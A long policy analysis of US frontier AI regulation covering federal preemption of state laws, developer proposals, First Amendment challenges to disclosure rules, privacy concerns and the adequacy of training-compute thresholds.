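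Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has pointed out that preemption is common in American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields, the federal government displaced the states where it had taken on checking products before use, which is stricter regulation than most of the AI industry wants. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence to operate. For medical devices, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law blocks many state-law claims over a device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. In 1996 it had refused the same protection to a device that went through a much lighter review.

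### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The industry came closest to winning in 2025, when a large budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators tried shortening the ban to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so the moratorium would have left almost no rules in place.

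The White House then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would give opponents a stronger legal basis for challenging state laws.

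The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered the states' supporters more in return. For three years, it would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people sell and use AI. Representative Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have enforced the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

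The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state might require chatbots for children to refuse certain requests. That law would regulate a product, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state was regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this sort of uncertainty to affect laws well beyond the three on frontier models.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to solve this by limiting preemption to named subjects. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Less than four months later, on 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaced this narrower clause with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. Hashim and colleagues report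 that neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act overrides stronger state laws either, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Federal preemption of state AI laws could still return. The Senate negotiators' September draft paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of those laws, according to Stan. A federal minimum standard does little for an industry that wants uniform rules, because California can still add its own requirements.

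### Why some supporters of federal rules reject preemption

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

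By preempting state law, the draft would have let a company in New York or Illinois wait 12 days longer to file an ordinary incident report. It would also have dropped the ownership filings those states require. In return, it offered twice-yearly audits by licensed verifiers, which no state requires, and a duty to report some incidents before anyone is hurt. A supporter of strong rules could reasonably have accepted that trade if it were brief, but it would have kept states from responding for three years while models changed every few months.

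Timing also creates a risk, because Congress can override a state law the day it passes a bill, but an agency needs years to write standards and find qualified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that companies could spend that time under neither system. OpenAI's blueprint calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once Congress has passed the framework or once it is working. A bill could settle this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

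Supporters of preemption reply that it may be needed to win votes. Cimino says that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit state or federal regulation. If their votes are necessary, refusing all preemption could mean that no federal law passes. But the bills of late 2026 suggest that their sponsors now think they can find the votes elsewhere, or would rather wait.

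### What the developers have proposed

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from burdensome state laws and a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Its June 2026 blueprint instead proposes to write the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law, strengthen them and then preempt the states. CAISI would test the most capable models before release once it had the staff, but could not block their release or delay it past a deadline.

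Companies would still have reasons to take a bad result seriously. They would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, they could be liable for severe harm, and federal agencies could use only frontier models that had gone through a recognised evaluation. These incentives work for a company that cares about its reputation and government contracts, but they would do less to stop one desperate to catch up, and none could undo an epidemic. The Institute for Security and Technology also asks why OpenAI would build a network of private assessors from scratch when the government could assess about five companies itself.

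Other developers have made less detailed proposals. In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the government license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Altman has since suggested a US-led international forum to set standards and analyse risks. Countries and companies that follow its rules would get access to the technology.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and the other state transparency laws, but Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, comparing AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. The framework Anthropic published with his essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Unlike the state laws, it would require them to report any theft of model weights, though they would have 15 days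 to do so. The framework includes several options for Congress to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic opposes preemption of state laws unless the federal law at least matches the framework's strongest measures.

Anthropic turned these ideas into legal text in the draft bill that Politico published in October. The table shows how the three documents differ.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
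|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Annual auditors, and technical assessors certified by CAISI | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Grounds for stopping it | None | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
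| State frontier laws | Preempted with the federal law in place | Preempted narrowly, and only by a rigorous federal law | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then have to make its own case to a federal judge, who would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. As Hashim reports, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider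 the harm of leaving the model available.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and reports this three days later. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model on the day of the report and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, people could keep using the model until Commerce had prepared a petition and won.

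Critics also objected to how the draft handled evaluators. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors, whom developers could pay, would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for these auditors later or to define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also preempted the states, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

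Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that reflected its framework. After several days of criticism, Cimino said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino defended going to court as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

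Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If Stanciuc is right, the draft would have prevented a repeat of the June directive against Anthropic and protected the company more than anyone else.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had copied the risk threshold from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider it. California uses the threshold mainly to decide which risks a company must plan for and report, whereas the draft would use it to decide which models the government could stop. A model likely to kill 40 people might therefore stay on the market.

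The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own conditions. Anthropic's framework would allow preemption only by a law as strong as the framework's best proposals, which include standards for evaluators and ways to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. The draft had no such standards. Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary orders after what happened in June, but its framework contains a better answer. An agency could restrict a model immediately in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

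## Civil liberties objections on speech, privacy and government power

Some civil liberties groups share the developers' fear of arbitrary government orders. They worry that officials who can demand reports about a model will also try to control its output or monitor its users. Other groups want more disclosure than current laws require, or think the laws address the wrong harms.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that many of the bills it has reviewed are unconstitutional, because "First Amendment doctrine does not reset itself after each technological advance." Its main concern there is speech that people create with AI, which frontier reporting laws don't restrict. The libertarian Cato Institute's complaint about the Defense Production Act focuses on presidential power.

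The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also defends free speech, but it supports compulsory disclosure. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that AI companies keep the public from learning how their systems work, and that courts should be lenient towards laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project joined another brief on the same side, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

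### Why a report can raise a free-speech question

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. The argument against a disclosure law has five steps:

1. A law that makes a company report or publish something compels it to speak.
2. The law dictates the subject, so it regulates the content of speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it.
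3. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, but the core meaning of that term is speech that proposes a sale. A safety report doesn't propose one.
4. Even if the report is commercial speech, the most lenient test covers only uncontroversial facts. Whether a model could help to cause an epidemic is a matter of opinion, and experts disagree.
5. The law therefore faces a demanding test, which it fails if the state could reach its goal with less compulsion, for instance by testing the model itself.

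*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests a court could choose from, and the result depends heavily on which one it chooses.

| Test | Where courts apply it | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | Be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome |
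| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |

The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so. According to a guide by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital rights group, a test that is even easier for the government to meet probably applies to disclosures about conduct it regulates. Such a disclosure would need only a rational connection to a legitimate interest unrelated to speech.

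Steps 3 and 4 are the most disputed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats information about an actual or potential sale as commercial speech even if the company would rather hide it. Without that rule, a drug company could object to listing side effects.

Courts have been less consistent about what counts as controversial. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about carrying phones in a pocket, but courts later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law that required every developer to print "this model could cause a catastrophe" would probably fail for the same reason. California, New York and Illinois don't dictate a conclusion, so a developer that finds little risk can say so.

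### What *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* decided

The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two other California disclosure laws in 2024. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, racism, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The court suggested that California could require a company to publish its existing policies. But it applied strict scrutiny because reporting in the state's categories forced the company to reveal its opinions on political controversies. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the blocked parts of that law.

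In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association challenged an online child protection law that required businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. It blocked the requirement because businesses had to give opinions about the harm that speech might do. The court added that making businesses report other kinds of risk might not be a problem.

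SB 53 requires large developers to assess risk, like the law in *NetChoice*, and to use the state's definition of catastrophic risk, somewhat like the law in *X Corp.* But the harms it covers are deaths and damage from weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so a court can judge a report on them without deciding which opinions are offensive.

The overlap with *NetChoice* is greatest where the danger is that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because an explanation is text. SB 53 reduces this overlap by excluding information that is already public in a similar form. California would find it easier to defend a law about rare, expert help with weapons than one about harmful content in general.

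### xAI's lawsuit and the Oregon drug case

The leading case on AI disclosure concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. xAI published a frontier safety framework the next day, according to the source list in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). No one seems to have sued yet over SB 53's reporting duties.

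Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the training data summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

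xAI also argued that California was trying to influence the viewpoints of its models by targeting the data behind them. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

California's victory was limited. Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" after both sides produced more evidence.

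The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question matters because AB 2013's list of 12 topics is only a minimum. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AB 2013, called xAI's chances of winning "probably pretty low."

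A case about drug prices could matter as much. Oregon requires drug companies to tell a state agency about large price increases and the reasons for them. The agency publishes the reports but usually withholds trade secrets. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* would also apply. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, would have struck down the duty to disclose pricing strategy but accepted duties to report facts such as the price, sales revenue and how long the drug had been on the market.

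The drug companies' association, PhRMA, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70% to 75% of the cases in which it makes this request. PhRMA (2026) objects to the use of intermediate scrutiny for all "government reporting requirements", so a broad ruling in its favour would affect reporting requirements well beyond the drug industry.

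### Testing an incident report and a risk assessment

In the earlier example, where a developer's stolen model shut down a hospital, the developer sends California a confidential report that briefly describes the attack and explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

The First Amendment still applies to the report even though it is confidential, as *NetChoice* showed. But nearly everything in the report is fact. The developer must judge whether the event meets the legal definition, but companies make this sort of judgement whenever they report an accident. An incident report also doesn't compel a political or ideological statement. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the Oregon decision means that reports to government face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they compel such a statement.

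The developer could reply that the Oregon case was about products on sale, whereas an incident might involve a model that nobody outside the company can buy. That might persuade a court that the report isn't commercial speech. Even then, California would have a good case, because it has a compelling interest in preventing deaths and often can't learn about an attack any other way. The duty also covers only a short list of events, so a court would probably uphold it.

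Now suppose, as an example with invented numbers, that the developer publishes a risk assessment for its next model. It states that the model correctly answered 30 of 200 expert questions about pathogens, that an outside laboratory ran the test, and that the company considers the remaining risk low.

The test score and the laboratory's involvement are facts about a product, much like the training-data summaries in xAI's case. The conclusion that the risk is low is an opinion, and a challenger would compare it to the assessments in *NetChoice*. California could answer that it asks only for a summary of the company's own assessment. The court in *X Corp.* was discussing policies that already existed, while SB 53 makes a large developer write a safety framework even if it had none, which limits how far the case supports the state.

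A published assessment is therefore more vulnerable than an incident report, although it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. If a court objected to the opinions, it might strike down only the requirement to give them, as Judge Bea wanted to do in the Oregon case, and the public would still get the test results. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempts honest mistakes, provided the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

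Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring test methods and results and leaving the company's overall judgement optional. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise asking for facts instead of judgements and connecting those facts to a product. But readers would then lose the company's own explanation of what a score of 30 out of 200 means, which may be the most useful part.

### Users' data and identity checks

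The three state frontier laws don't require developers to identify users in incident reports. But if someone used a model to plan an attack, a description of the incident could include what that person typed. Some proposals in Congress would require developers to share much more. The July FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a company's unredacted records, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand training data, which can include personal information.

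Legal demands already cover the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Banking shows how a reporting duty can grow. American financial institutions can face heavy penalties for failing to report a suspicious transaction but face little risk for reporting an innocent one, and they filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. The frontier laws avoid this for now because they require companies to report a few kinds of serious events, not suspicious users.

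Supporters also argue that agencies can keep reported information confidential. In Oregon, drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the agency had not published any of them when the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025. But an agency that keeps users' data from the public can still read it, and might pass it to the police. A stronger safeguard would forbid companies to include users' identities or conversations in their reports unless someone's life is in danger, and require officials to get a warrant in all other cases. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would put a similar limit on the Act's survey power.

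Identity checks on customers of computing services raise a broader privacy problem. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The checks would also have covered people who rented a small server for a website, including dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous. The department seems never to have finished the rule. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a narrower version for customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

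A high threshold would answer most of this objection. If the check began at 10^24 operations, 1% of the usual American threshold for a frontier model, it would apply only to customers using about 560,000 chip-hours or more, on the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips. That much computing would cost $1.1 million at $2 an hour, and few dissidents spend that much. A developer could try to escape the check by splitting its work among several cloud companies, but training one model across them would be difficult.

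### Punishing a developer or shaping its answers

Officials have already tried to influence models' output. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. That month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". The government can choose what it buys, but a developer that sells the same model to all its customers may change the model's answers for all of them to keep a federal contract.

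The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence that officials may also punish a developer. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military supply chain. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

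None of these officials needed a frontier reporting law to apply pressure. A licensing law would give them another way to do it, because an agency could delay a disfavoured company's model by claiming that it needed more tests. Disclosure rules give officials less power, although they can still use open-ended questions to harass a company. The 2024 BIS proposal, whose questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, would have been easier to abuse than SB 53's short incident form.

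Narrow definitions help keep officials from using these laws to police speech. An official who asked about a model's views on immigration under SB 53 would have no basis in the law, because those views have nothing to do with whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities regulation, because SB 315 makes companies disclose risks without giving the state power to decide which outputs are good or bad. By contrast, the firm thinks Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination was an attempt to tell developers what their models should say. xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the Colorado law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

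Court review protects a developer only if there is a decision to review. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not suppress speech they dislike by threatening businesses, but a company has to prove the threat. That is hard if the pressure comes in a phone call and the company wants the government's goodwill. A statute could require officials to put every request to delay or restrict a model in writing, with reasons, and to tell Congress how many requests they made.

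### Publishing open models

Rules on open models raise a different free-speech question, because releasing an open model means publishing its weights. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, backed a similar challenge by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish encryption code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The court later withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules.

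Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author meant. Courts also let governments restrict code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support approval rules for models that can attack computer networks.

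If a court treated the release of weights as speech, an approval law would need strong procedural protections. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A law that made developers prove their models are safe, with no deadline for a decision, would conflict with the requirements on speed and burden of proof.

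Disclosure requirements can burden open developers too. AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, as Popular AI points out, and it covers free services and people who substantially modify someone else's model. A student who fine-tunes an open model and puts it online for Californians might have to describe data that the original developer never fully disclosed. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a student can't afford.

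### The harms these laws leave out

Other civil liberties groups object that laws about catastrophes do nothing for people AI systems are already hurting. EPIC's 2023 report *Generating Harms* described problems such as harassment, invasion of privacy and discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that Biden's 2023 order did too little to protect people from police use of AI.

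The ACLU represented Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. No frontier law would have required anyone to report that arrest, because the software was far too small to count as a frontier model and the harm to one man fell far below the threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. A hiring program that unfairly rejected thousands of people would not meet that threshold either, because the harm would not be death or serious injury.

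Supporters of the frontier laws reply that other laws, including civil rights, privacy and consumer protection laws, cover these harms. That answer depends on states remaining free to pass and enforce such laws. The ACLU, EPIC and CDT all opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

Requiring frontier reports to cover everyday harms would raise the free-speech objections. If a state made developers assess whether their chatbots spread misinformation or hateful ideas, the law would closely resemble the one in *X Corp.* A state could more easily defend a requirement to report facts, such as how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people of different races or how many job applicants a program rejects in each age group. Those duties would make more sense for the companies and police departments that use the systems than for the developer of a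 general model, which may not know how its customers use it.

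## Whether training compute picks out the right models

A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts students and most start-ups from the frontier laws, but it may miss some dangerous models. Developers now get more capability from each operation than they did when the US government chose that number in 2023, and they can improve models further after training ends.

People also disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the leading models of the day or every model above a fixed level of danger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose this growth continues and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^26 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep up with the leading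 models, or fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered.

### Why governments count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance but not its test scores, which is one reason Heim and Koessler (2024) called compute the most suitable measure then available. A company that rents out chips can also check a developer's compute figure without seeing its data or designs, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues' 2025 study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*.

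A higher threshold spares more small firms. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, while a run at the EU's threshold costs about $11 million, which many more companies can afford.

Support for thresholds has become more qualified. Heim also worked on the Commission study, which found that the link between compute and capability had weakened. It recommended using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter and should not be used alone.

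The California report also noted that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. Biden's 2023 order had a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but the state laws that followed cover only general-purpose models. They would therefore not cover a specialised model that designs viruses, whatever its size.

### How a cheaper model catches up

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, beat OpenAI's original GPT-4 on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, although it took far less compute to train. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, over six times as many.

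A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3's base model mainly through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for right answers to practice problems. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. R1 scored 80% on a hard American school mathematics contest, against 39% for V3. California counts reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 total, but training like R1's adds little to that total even when it greatly improves the model.

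Distillation from a larger model can also keep a capable small model below a threshold. For example, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must add to this only the compute used to generate the larger model's answers. If a model with 1 trillion parameters generated all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would add 2 × 10^25 operations and bring the small model above the EU threshold. If it generated only a tenth of them, the total would be about 5 × 10^24, and the small model would stay below the threshold.

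A developer can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the EU threshold nor the one in the 2023 order counts this computation. Suppose a small model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts and tests each on a copy of the program, the chance that at least one works is:

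1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check the results. Hackers often can, but a terrorist with 50 different recipes for a pathogen would have no easy way to find the one that works.

### How well compute predicts danger

No study seems to have directly measured how well training compute predicts dangerous capabilities, and the closest evidence is about general ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an index built from many benchmarks, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Compute therefore seems to be a fair guide to general ability, at least among models built with similar methods.

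Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer that increases its spending every year with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the developer on the fixed budget eventually catches up. On many measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader stays ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, argued more simply that the advantage of very large models shrinks, so restricting compute might not stop powerful AI from spreading.

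The right threshold may therefore depend on the kind of danger. Once a model can give an amateur working instructions for making a pathogen, a better model probably adds little. Models trained with less compute would eventually reach that point too, so a fixed threshold would only work temporarily. Hacking may be different, because defenders use AI too and an attacker may need a better model than theirs. In that case, the largest models would remain the most important ones to watch.

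Models trained with less than 10^26 operations could soon catch up with those above that threshold. In October 2026, the best open model on an index of hacking ability matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But this compares open models with closed ones rather than small training runs with large ones, so it doesn't show that a model below the threshold has caught up.

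Puri (*Small models, big threats*, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters a model needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. But a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train if it is trained on ten times as many tokens. The finding is therefore better evidence that capable models are getting easier to run than that they now take less compute to train.

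Puri also estimated that ten older Nvidia chips could run any of the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning or deepfake campaigns in the study. Common business and research uses of AI needed more computing power than the campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary work. This is a good argument against relying on compute thresholds to prevent fraud. It applies less to the frontier laws, because few of these campaigns would kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

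### How many models the thresholds cover

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models had exceeded 10^25. It had no compute figure for eight of the 33, and its estimates based on test scores were off by an average factor of 2.2. Developers can count their own operations fairly well, but outsiders often can't check whether a company near a threshold has crossed it.

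Two forecasts from that spring predicted rapid growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected the largest training run and the number of notable models each year. The ranges below are Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's low and high scenarios.

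| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The first of these dates is weeks away, but there seems to be no reliable current count to compare with the forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and fivefold annual growth would have made the largest run about ten times bigger by now. Growth may have slowed, but developers have probably also stopped publishing the figures.

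The number of models above the threshold could grow without adding many regulated companies, since one developer may train several. Regulators could keep the number of models stable by tying the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date, which fits the Commission study's advice to focus on the top 10 to 20. However, developers can't calculate that threshold if a rival keeps the compute used for the largest run secret, so an agency would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold. A dangerous model could also stop being covered because someone else had trained a bigger one.

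### Revenue, spending and measured capability

Lawmakers could instead select companies or models by revenue, development spending or test results.

| Test | When the developer knows the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models, and extra computation during use |
| Annual revenue | At the end of the year | Companies that sell nothing |
| Development spending | As it spends the money | Cheap copies of expensive models |
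| Measured capability | During or after training | Dangers that nobody tested for |

Suppose well-known researchers raise $6 billion and start a company with no products. In 2027 the company has no revenue, but it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The final run costs about $340 million at $2 per chip-hour, and staff, experiments and other computing bring the year's development spending to $1.5 billion.

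This company falls below the revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so those states do not require it to have a safety framework. If it started selling the model in 2028 and earned $600 million that year, California's heavier duties would begin in 2029, two years after the training run.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover the company in 2027, because spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development is enough to qualify, even without revenue. The upper tiers of the July FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because they require revenue as well as spending.

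Spending thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, so Anthropic spent less than that on development. Even so, a fixed threshold of $1 billion a year will probably cover more companies over time.

Once a law covers a company, it could apply to everything the company builds instead of only to models above a threshold. The company could then no longer avoid the rules by distilling a large model into a small one. This approach also suits risks that come from the company itself, such as weak security or unsupervised research agents. It would not reach a company that isn't covered but distills someone else's model.

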